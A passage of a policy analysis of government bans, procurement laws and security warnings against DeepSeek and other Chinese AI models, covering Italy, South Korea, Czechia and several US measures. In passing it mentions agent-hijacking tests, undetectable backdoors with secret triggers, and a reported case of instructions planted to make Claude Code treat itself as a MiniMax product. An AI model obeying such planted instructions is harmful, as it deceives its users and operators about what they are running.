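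The United States was less consistent. The Navy's instruction covered DeepSeek's models in any form. In August 2025, the University of Idaho, acting on Energy Department requirements, barred DeepSeek from all devices the department owned, explicitly including downloadable open-weight models. Christakis and Raj interpret this as recognition that a model running locally could have vulnerabilities of its own. CAISI measured that kind of risk in a report published nearly eight weeks after the university announced its ban.

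### Italy's order against the service

Italy's measure is based on privacy law and is not specific to government phones, though it is often listed among the device bans. On 28 January, the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek had used to train its model.

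The two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. They had also withdrawn the app from Italian app stores. The Garante's press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls the answer completely insufficient. *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, a summary of the order by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that Italians could still reach the service through its website. The Garante therefore concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service in Italy and had to comply with the GDPR.

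Italy's data protection authority found several breaches. DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English and did not properly explain the legal basis for each use of the data. The company had no representative in the EU, and the authority considered its storage of data in China a violation of the GDPR's security requirements. On 30 January the authority banned DeepSeek from processing any Italian user's data, whether or not the user worked for the government.

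The Garante had treated an American company in much the same way, so DeepSeek's nationality is not a good explanation for this order. The regulator banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over similar failings, lifted the ban within weeks after OpenAI made changes, and fined the company €15 million in December 2024. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy for Europe in February 2025 and appointed an EU representative in May, but according to Christakis and Raj, the Italian ban was still in force in January 2026.

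Other European regulators had less success. In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner notified Apple and Google that DeepSeek's app was illegal content and urged them to consider blocking it in Germany. Neither blocked it. Christakis also doubts the commissioner's legal argument, which relied on GDPR rules about transferring data abroad. Under the European regulators' own guidelines, those rules don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users, though the company's other GDPR duties do.

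### South Korea's investigation

Several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own systems. Separately, the country's privacy regulator got the company to stop offering its app to new users. News reports often conflate the two actions. The regulator's investigation produced the most detailed public account of where DeepSeek sent people's data.

DeepSeek launched its Korean service on 15 January 2025. On 31 January, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) asked the company how it handled personal data, and within days the regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending user data to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By mid-February, before the PIPC had finished its inquiry, the ministries of defence, foreign affairs, trade and the interior had blocked the service.

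The National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, published its own criticisms on 9 February. It said that DeepSeek used everything people typed to train its model, shared user data with advertisers without limit, and could send chat records to servers belonging to Chinese companies. The agency, too, mentioned typing patterns, which DeepSeek later denied collecting.

On 15 February, at the PIPC's request, DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores. People who already had the app could keep using it. The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025) reports that the regulator planned to inspect the service thoroughly during the suspension. The regulator had inspected six major AI services the year before, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

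The regulator announced its findings on 24 April. Between 15 January and 15 February, DeepSeek had sent Korean users' information to three companies in China and one in the United States. It had not asked for consent, and its privacy policy did not mention the transfers. One of the Chinese companies, the ByteDance-affiliated cloud provider Volcano Engine, received users' device and network details and the text of their prompts.

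DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app, and that Volcano operated separately from ByteDance. The regulator answered that neither purpose required sending whole prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek had stopped sending them on 10 April.

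The regulator estimated that the transfers might have affected about 1.5 million users, but that number may be too high. Radio Free Asia reports that the app had about 50,000 users a day during its month of service, and 50,000 times 30 is 1.5 million. If the regulator calculated it this way, it counted someone who opened the app every day as thirty people, and the true number would be lower, perhaps much lower. The transfers were a breach whatever the total, because DeepSeek had neither told its users about them nor asked for their consent.

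The investigation established that prompts had gone to a company in China that did not need them, but not that the Chinese state had seen them. According to MLex's *China denies data collection, storage requests amid South Korea's DeepSeek allegations* (2025), China's foreign ministry responded that China had never required companies to collect or store data unlawfully for the government and never would. This is a weak reassurance because the usual fear is that Chinese law makes such requests lawful.

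During the inspection, DeepSeek corrected some of the problems by letting users opt out of having their prompts used for training, introducing age checks and writing a privacy policy in Korean. The PIPC then recommended that the company delete the prompts sent to Volcano and improve its security. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek partially accepted the recommendations. Downloads resumed on 28 April, but this did not oblige any ministry to unblock the service. The regulator planned further inspections.

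### The Czech warning

The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, gave much fuller reasons than most governments. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (9 July 2025) covers the app, website and API on devices that connect to critical or otherwise important information systems. It exempts security research, as well as open-source models that run locally and cannot contact DeepSeek's servers.

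Under Czech law, such a warning requires operators of the systems concerned to rate the threat as "High", meaning likely to very likely, in their risk assessments and to take measures against it, but it is not a ban. The ban came from the government, which approved a resolution on the same day with instructions for ministries and other central authorities, according to NÚKIB (2025). Prime Minister Petr Fiala said that the government had acted after receiving the warning (Associated Press, *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns*, 2025). Few of the other bans are so clearly linked to a published finding.

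The Czech agency NÚKIB cites two Chinese legal requirements. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work and keep it confidential. Rules from 2021 require technology companies to report security flaws to the government within two days and forbid them to tell foreign organisations. NÚKIB also cites a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, which had been attacking a Czech foreign ministry network since 2022. Because DeepSeek's app also collects everything users type and stores it in China, the agency considered it highly likely that China would use the company's products for intelligence.

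The first two steps would apply to almost any Chinese online service, but the findings specific to DeepSeek concern its app. NÚKIB reports that the iPhone version turned off an Apple feature that prevents apps from sending unencrypted data, used an outdated encryption method, and stored encryption keys in its own code, where attackers could find them. The Android version did not properly verify that it was connected to a genuine server, so an attacker on public Wi-Fi could impersonate the server and steal passwords. The agency credits some of these findings to its own analysis and others to unnamed partners.

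The agency also worried about the API, because other companies' software could use it to send data to DeepSeek even if the app was removed from staff phones.

NÚKIB also cites weaker evidence. It treats the founder's attendance at a symposium with the Chinese premier as a sign of deeper ties to the state, and says he was "probably" involved in research with military uses through his university professor. Neither is good evidence that the state controls the company. The agency also relied on classified information, which outsiders cannot assess.

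NÚKIB also listed ten countries and territories that had already acted against DeepSeek, and argued that such a varied group must have assessed the risk objectively. But several of those governments had cited the same privacy policy or published no evidence, so the ten decisions were not all independent findings. The list includes Italy, whose order concerned privacy law, and India, whose Finance Ministry had also warned against ChatGPT. Counting bans this way can make the case look stronger with each new ban, even if there is no new evidence.

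NÚKIB also described how DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss Tiananmen Square and repeated the Communist Party's position on Taiwan. It said these points went "beyond the justification" for the warning, but added that other companies' products that use the API could show the same slant.

DeepSeek could fix the flaws in its app, as it fixed some of its privacy failings in South Korea, but it cannot change Chinese law. The Korean regulator asked what the company had done with people's data and could accept corrections. NÚKIB also asked what the Chinese government might make the company do, and a software update would not remove that risk. In September 2025, NÚKIB (2025) applied the same reasoning in a similar warning about all technologies that send data to China or allow remote administration from there, again without banning them directly.

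### Bans first, model tests later

CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after the Navy's instruction and twelve weeks after the Czech ban, so it cannot have caused any of the measures in the table. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose bureaus had told their staff not to use DeepSeek about six months before the evaluation came out.

The House Select Committee's report of 16 April was the closest thing to an earlier government test. According to Radio Free Asia, the report found that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85 per cent of responses to suit the Chinese Communist Party, presumably on politically sensitive subjects. Most of the governments in the table had acted before it was published.

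CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, a use that many of the bans did not cover. An agency in Prague or Adelaide could do much the same under the exemption for local models, so CAISI's results are most useful to agencies that want to use that exemption. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the evaluation particularly instructive because it covered locally run weights. An official who only has to decide whether to allow the app would learn more from the Korean investigation.

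The later measures were not based on model tests either. On 22 October 2025, three weeks after CAISI's report, Australia required federal agencies to follow a new technology standard that lists prohibited products. Cyber Daily quotes Foster citing foreign interference, espionage and sabotage as the reasons. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* still listed the original DeepSeek direction in 2026. The Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* lists DeepSeek alongside TikTok and the Russian security company Kaspersky.

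LaHood made the clearest attempt to use CAISI's findings to support a device ban, though the ban was still only a bill. He and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer had introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act on 7 February 2025, nearly eight months before the evaluation. Gottheimer called the app "a five-alarm national security fire" and said there was evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using it to steal Americans' data. Congress had still not passed the bill by late January 2026.

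No government in the table is known to have lifted its device ban, though the Korean app suspension ended after DeepSeek met enough of the regulator's demands. The South Australian ruling and the Czech warning set no such conditions, so DeepSeek could fix every flaw in its app, or do much better on CAISI's tests, and still be barred from official devices.

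## Laws that bar agencies from buying Chinese models

Bans on using DeepSeek's app on government phones do little about software that agencies buy with a Chinese model built into it. Since February 2025, members of Congress and federal departments have written procurement bans to address this. None of them depends on how a model performs in a test. Some are in force against DeepSeek, and others are still bills that would cover many more Chinese developers.

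### The two bills of 2025

The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), which Gottheimer and LaHood introduced on 7 February 2025, is the narrowest of these measures. It would give the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove DeepSeek's application from their systems. According to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the Senate version covers the DeepSeek application and any successor "application or service" from High-Flyer or a company it owns. An agency that ran the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model on its own server could argue that it was using neither the application nor a successor.

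OMB would have to consult the heads of procurement, cybersecurity, intelligence and defence, but not NIST. According to PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*, the standards would include exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. Because the bill names DeepSeek, no change the company made to the app would end the ban.

The sponsors' reasons also concerned the app. ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices* reports that they cited the Chinese government's ability to use it for surveillance and misinformation. LaHood said that no company tied to the Chinese Communist Party should obtain sensitive government or personal data, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI's evaluation came almost eight months later. The bill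 was still in committee in mid-2026.

The second bill applies to AI from certain countries rather than to a named company. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) in June 2025, and John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, backed a House version. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, the interagency group that also recommends supply-chain exclusion orders, would have 60 days to list all AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and would update the list at least every 180 days.

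The bill treats a company as a foreign adversary entity if it has its headquarters or main place of business in one of those countries, if investors from them own at least 20 per cent of it, or if they direct or control it. An American start-up with enough Chinese investment could therefore fall under the bill, whatever its model does. But this definition appears only in the part about excluding products. The part that creates the list uses the term "foreign adversary", which the bill defines elsewhere as the country. The drafters presumably meant the list to include companies' models too, but a listed company could object that the text doesn't cover them.

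Moolenaar describes the bill as "banning all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems". The Senate text is weaker. It requires each agency head to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" the AI on the list, using existing powers. An agency could apparently consider a model and keep it, although most officials would be reluctant to defend that choice to Congress. After notifying OMB and two congressional committees, an agency head can also approve an exception for scientific research, testing and evaluation, counterterrorism, counterintelligence, or the protection of mission-critical work.

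A model can come off the list only if its owner certifies that no foreign adversary produced or developed it and the council agrees. A Chinese developer that fixed every weakness CAISI found still could not get its model removed, because the certification concerns only the model's origin.

Neither CAISI nor NIST appears in the bill's text. NIST's parent department, Commerce, sits on the council and could bring it test results, but the council would have no reason under the bill to ask for them. A year earlier, Congress had considered a larger role for NIST in the *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions Act of 2024*, under which NIST's head would have helped draw up a similar list. That bill's criteria also concerned origin, such as whether a product used software from a "foreign person of concern", so NIST would have checked suppliers rather than tested models.

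In The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over 'threat'* (2025), Krishnamoorthi says the country cannot let "hostile regimes" embed their code in its most sensitive systems. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, links the Senate bill to reports that DeepSeek and other companies stored American users' data in China. Krishnamoorthi also tried to add the text to a larger House bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025). The Senate version was still in committee in mid-2026, and that October Moolenaar was still describing what it would do "if passed".

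### The defence act for 2026

Congress acted in December 2025 through the annual law that authorises military spending. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove all AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from the department's systems and devices. The requirement also covers AI from any company that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 per cent stake.

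Section 1532 covers artificial intelligence "developed by" DeepSeek, not only its app. That includes R1's weights wherever they run, so a defence office cannot avoid the ban by hosting them itself. The Czech warning and the Australian state of Victoria's direction have exemptions for locally run models, but Section 1532 does not.

Contractors also may not use the banned AI to perform a defence contract. A firm that uses DeepSeek to help write a report for the Pentagon breaks the rule, even if the report contains no software. This section does not bar the same firm from using DeepSeek for an unrelated commercial customer.

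For other Chinese developers, the section only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance. The guidance could cover companies based in China, on certain government lists, or under Chinese ownership or influence, if the Secretary determines that their AI poses a national security risk. Contractors would then have to stop using that AI too. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says section 1532 bans AI from China and the other covered nations outright, which overstates the text. The law firm Freshfields more carefully describes it as aimed mainly at one corporate family, but advises contractors to investigate the origins and ownership of any AI they use.

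Under the section, an evaluation could matter only in the Secretary's risk determination. The section does not require the Secretary to order one, and it does not mention CAISI or NIST. Testing is one of the grounds for a waiver, along with scientific research, counterterrorism and mission-critical work, so the Pentagon may run DeepSeek's models to evaluate them. The section has no procedure for lifting the ban if a model does well.

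The same act has a narrower DeepSeek provision for the intelligence agencies. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the Director of National Intelligence must write standards for removing the "DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems, including those that contractors operate. The standards must allow exceptions for research and national security. As with the similar wording in the 2025 device bill, it is unclear whether the quoted phrase covers model weights. The CIA could therefore face a looser rule than the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department and must also follow section 1532.

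The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. DeepSeek's models are excluded before the assessment that American models have to pass.

### The removal order for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies had no equivalent ban until the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and third-party products that use DeepSeek "implementations", and that private businesses and individuals may still use them. DHS dated the order 24 July 2026 but did not publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, until 20 October.

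The delay matters to agencies that want to keep a product. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies have 60 days from issuance to request an exception and must give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on mission-critical work. CISA decides whether to grant it. The notice does not explain how to count the 60 days, but if they started on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication.

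DHS relied mainly on material other than model evaluations, although an exclusion order is the kind of ban most likely to draw on one. Bot Mutiny does not mention CAISI, and its footnotes cite sources including DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar likewise credited his committee's investigation.

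These sources support a ban on the app. They offer much less support for banning an American company's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, which the order also covers. To justify that part of the ban, DHS says the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Evidence of an actual vulnerability, agent hijacking, would have supported the broader ban better, and CAISI had published such evidence almost ten months before the date on the order.

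Read strictly, the order may also require CAISI to get an exception from CISA to keep testing DeepSeek's models. CAISI is part of NIST, a civilian agency, and it evaluates the models by running their weights on cloud servers.

*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party implementations as a major tracking challenge. The only precedent is the council's first exclusion order, issued in 2025 against Acronis, a backup and security software company. *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, removed Acronis from its online store and told contractors to search their catalogues and plan regular checks with their subcontractors. A renamed DeepSeek model behind another company's interface is harder to spot than Acronis,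 which contractors can find in a list of installed software.

### The 2027 defence bill and derivative models

The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would deal with renamed models directly. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes section 1651 of the bill, which would require the Secretary to do what is now optional. The Pentagon would have to issue binding guidance against buying, deploying or using models from a list of Chinese developers that includes DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. Because the ban would again depend on the developer's name, it would cover GLM-5.2, which resisted every known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, as well as R1.

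Section 1651 would also cover derivative models, which Zhou describes as models whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive "substantially" from a restricted model. The bill lists four ways this can happen: fine-tuning (further training on new examples), distillation, merging, and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

A quantised copy of Qwen is clearly still Qwen, and the small Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers would clearly be derivatives by distillation, although their original weights came from Meta. But if a developer averages the weights of a Qwen model with those of two American models, whether the merged model is a derivative depends on what "substantially" means. It is also unclear how much of a model's training text must come from another model to count as distillation. Developers commonly train one model on another's answers,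 and some may not have kept track of which model produced which text.

The four methods also differ in how easy they are to detect. Fine-tuning and quantisation usually leave the weights close to the original, so someone with both files can compare them. Distillation reproduces a model's behaviour in another model whose weights may be unrelated, so comparing the files may show nothing. An inspector would then need the developer's training records, or would have to look for telltale patterns in the model's answers, which are much weaker evidence. The rule is therefore easiest to enforce against companies that made small changes to a Chinese model, and its drafters probably had those companies in mind.

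The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency found that developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove the political slant, which is a sensible reason for bans to cover modified versions. The risk of hijacking is a weaker reason, because further training could make a model either better or worse at ignoring planted instructions, and only testing the finished product would show which.

Section 1651 was not yet law in mid-October 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes two versions of the defence bill, one that the full House had passed and one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. The two chambers must agree on one text, and they often drop provisions that appear in only one version.

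On 1 October 2026, Gottheimer and the Republican Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would extend a similar ban to the whole federal government. According to Zhou, the bill would stop agencies from buying or using models developed by "foreign entities of concern" and give OMB 60 days to write the rules. Agencies would also have to remove such models from existing systems and could not buy software that relies on them, even from an American company. Like Gottheimer's first bill, it allows limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The bill was two weeks old when Zhou wrote, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

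| Measure | Status | What triggers the ban | What the ban covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | In committee, mid-2026 | DeepSeek's name | The application and its successors |
| No Adversarial AI Act | In committee, mid-2026 | Ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Listed AI, which agencies must consider removing |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | Law since December 2025 | DeepSeek's or High-Flyer's name | All their AI, on defence systems and in contractors' work |
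| Defence act for 2026, section 6604 | Law since December 2025 | DeepSeek's name | The application, on intelligence agencies' national security systems |
| DHS order | Dated July 2026, published in October | DeepSeek's name | DeepSeek products and third-party products built on them, in civilian agencies |
| Senate defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | Bill, October 2026 | The names of ten or more developers | Their models and derivative models, at the Pentagon |
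| China FIREWALL Act | Bill, October 2026 | A developer that is a "foreign entity of concern" | Its models and software that relies on them, in all agencies |

### The contract clause

The GSA has also been writing conditions into its own contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a GSA draft from February 2026, defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It banned foreign AI systems from GSA contracts, including any component that a non-American entity had developed or controlled, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. The ban would have excluded France's Mistral as well as DeepSeek, and perhaps any product with a foreign open-source component.

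By June, the GSA had replaced the ban with a requirement to keep models under American jurisdiction. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, noted that contractors would have to pass the terms on to every developer, operator and service provider in the model's supply chain, including those with no part in the contract. Nvidia objected, saying that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

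The GSA partly accepted this. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause in effect since 19 October 2026 applies its pass-on requirements only to subcontractors that handle government data. Contractors also need not pass on the foreign-control terms for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Models with only open weights are not exempt. The distinction makes some sense for security, since an inspector can search published training data for signs of tampering. The exemption would help few well-known models, Chinese or American, because their developers rarely publish their training data.

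The clause is also the only one of these measures that provides for testing. It lets the government run automated assessments of a contractor's model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors", and suspend use of the model at any time. But it sets no pass mark, and a good result does not exempt a contractor from the foreign-control terms.

### Whether to go by origin or by test results

Legislators have practical reasons to base bans on a model's country of origin rather than its test scores. A contracting officer can look up where a company is headquartered but cannot easily judge the results of a hijacking test. Test results also go out of date quickly, so a law that depended on them would require new tests for every release.

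Tests also miss some risks, and would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". It also compares them to equipment from Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent billions of dollars to replace. The comparison is only partly convincing, because replacing a model requires expensive retraining and retesting but no physical work on radio masts.

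A model's country of origin is a poor guide to the weaknesses that evaluators can measure. A ban based on origin excludes a Chinese model that resists hijacking but allows an American or French one that may not. It also gives Chinese developers no commercial reason to fix their models for government buyers, since no improvement would make the models eligible.

Origin is a reasonable criterion for the hosted service, where the main worry is Chinese law. When an agency runs the weights on its own server, testing the model would be more informative than knowing its origin, except about backdoors. Section 1532 and the DHS order apply the origin criterion to both, though Congress could have written separate rules.

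A workable test-based rule would need a named test, a pass mark, someone to run the test, and retesting whenever the model or its tools changed. CAISI's hijacking tests could serve as the named test. But CAISI had stopped publishing by November 2026, so a rule that depended on its results would have no current ones to use.

### A contractor with a Qwen model

Suppose a small company in Virginia sells agencies a program that sorts and summarises letters from the public. The program uses a Qwen model that the company downloaded and fine-tuned on a few thousand old letters. It runs on American cloud servers, and Alibaba, which developed Qwen, never sees the letters.

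The company first has to know which version of Qwen it has. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own versions of Qwen, trained on R1's answers. If the company's engineers started from one of those, DeepSeek counts as the model's developer under section 1532, and the company may not use the model in a defence contract. The DHS order very probably covers it too. If they started from Alibaba's own release, neither ban applies. The original file name would usually show which version they used, but the company may have bought the model from a subcontractor who renamed it.

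If the model is Alibaba's own, whether an agency can buy the program depends largely on the agency. A civilian agency still can, but under a GSA contract the company must address the foreign-control terms, because Qwen has open weights but not open training data. The company could argue that it doesn't have to pass the terms on to Alibaba because Alibaba handles no government data. It would be wise to get the contracting officer's view in writing.

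Qwen is banned at the Pentagon only if the Secretary has used the power to issue guidance on other Chinese developers. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is on the "1260H list", the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo, tells contracting officers not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company on that basis when they apply the department's rules on prohibited sources. The memo does not mention AI models. A few months later, the Senate bill named Alibaba among the developers whose models the Pentagon would have to ban.

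If section 1651 became law, the company would have to replace the model for its defence customers, because a fine-tuned Qwen is a derivative. The China FIREWALL Act would presumably have the same effect for its civilian customers. The company could instead fine-tune an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or Nvidia's Nemotron, on the same letters. But if it had used Qwen to write the sample summaries for training, reusing them might count as distillation, and the new model could be a derivative too. The company would then need new summaries from another source, and records to prove where they came from.

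The company would then have to test the program again, partly because the new model might handle malicious letters differently. Under the GSA clause, it has seven days to tell the government about any material change that makes the answers less accurate or more biased, or that weakens the safeguards. Replacing Qwen to comply with another rule could therefore require the company to report the change under the GSA clause.

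The company's programmers might also use a Chinese model to write code. The GSA clause generally does not cover tools that contractors use internally and do not deliver to the government. Section 1532 does cover them, so a programmer who works on a defence contract cannot use DeepSeek even if none of its output reaches the customer. Zhou expects such rules to discourage government suppliers from using Chinese models even where the law allows it. A small company might well find it easier to ban them all than to keep track of who may use which.

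In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website used a model from Alibaba. Neither section 1532 nor the DHS order names Alibaba, so the report is poor evidence that agencies ignore the bans. It suggests, though, that concern about DeepSeek had not led every agency to check where its other models came from.

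## Security warnings and pressure on private companies

American companies that do no government work are free to use Chinese models. Since the spring of 2026, federal officials and members of Congress have tried to discourage them from doing so with warnings, public letters and threats of regulation. Officials can do this without a new law and without showing that a particular model is unsafe.

### The July debate over Kimi K3

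Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and within days Trump administration officials were again discussing how to limit American use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes a plan to rely on procurement rules, threats of Entity List listings and publicity about security flaws instead of a formal ban. One person familiar with the plan called it "slower and more durable". Axios published its report on 20 July, three days before CAISI and UK AISI released the assessment in which CAISI found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2. The debate therefore began before the assessment was published, though officials may have seen early results.

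The administration had considered stronger measures before. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers and had looked at adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List. The NSA and the White House's cyber office had considered warning businesses about the models. A proposed executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability if attackers compromised them. Few hosts could honestly give that guarantee, because no test can rule out a backdoor, so the order might have worked like a ban. Officials who worried about innovation stopped these proposals, but several of those officials had left by July.

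Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and Americans can still download its models. ChinaTechNews.com therefore overstates the legal effect of a listing when it writes that one would effectively block American access to a developer's technology. A listing could still frighten off corporate customers, which may be why officials found the threat useful. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it seemed certain the administration would list some Chinese technology companies. Four months later, officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

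Supporters of restrictions could cite government tests. In August, a researcher writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued that five CAISI reports had found serious security flaws and deep ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Chinese models, and called the models' safeguards "consistently weak". In Just Security, a law and policy website, the same researcher proposed that the government and American developers write testing standards for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and political slant. A model from any country would count as safe if it passed.

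This would be fairer than a ban based on origin. The researcher added that no Chinese model would come close to passing, but that is hard to know before anyone has written the standard. A month earlier, CAISI had called GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security "mixed", and the model had resisted every known hijacking attack CAISI tried. Backdoors are also harder to test for than the proposal implies. NIST could issue such standards under its existing powers, but it could not make anyone follow them.

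David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, saw a commercial motive behind the push for restrictions. He wrote on X that the leading closed labs, which he called a duopoly, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios's sources partly supported him, saying large AI companies or their allies had proposed limits on open models every few months. A commercial motive is a good reason to want evidence from testers who don't sell a rival product, though it doesn't make a security finding wrong.

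On 24 July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American companies published a three-page letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that such restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, and that the United States should build a strong open ecosystem of its own (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Some of these companies also have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells the processors that run them and both Nvidia and Meta publish their own. A rule that covered only Chinese models would not restrict theirs, so the letter is a stronger argument against limits on all open models than against limits on Chinese ones.

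Chinese models can also be useful for defence. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that one of them, apparently GLM-5.2, had just helped contain a cyber incident involving OpenAI. Defenders who had chosen not to use Chinese models would have needed another tool. Still, a single case is weak evidence about whether these models help attackers or defenders more.

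### The September advisory on distillation

The administration also accused Chinese developers of copying American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the accusation in April. He said that distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it could strip out guardrails. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation.

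The NSA, CISA and FBI detailed the accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory on 8 September. They wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it, and they thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

Much of the advisory describes the developers' alleged methods. It says they reached American models through cloud providers, services that hide who is sending a query, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers. When an American company blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. They also checked the models' answers for signs of tampering by American companies and tried to extract the models' written reasoning, which can teach a new model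 more than the final answers alone. MiniMax allegedly planted instructions meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies say which models each developer copied, but some of the details are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and given the wrong period, but the entry cannot be right as written. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without proxies or shared accounts.

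The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is also hard to judge from the figures, because a token count alone doesn't establish how much of a model's ability came from elsewhere. The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so ten billion would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. This percentage probably understates the effect of distillation, because developers use distilled answers mainly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can make a large difference.

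These problems do not refute the main accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic, which hold the account records, had both said earlier in 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, were distilling their models on a large scale. The agencies' entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models, periods and skills but include no records or sample exchanges that an outsider could check.

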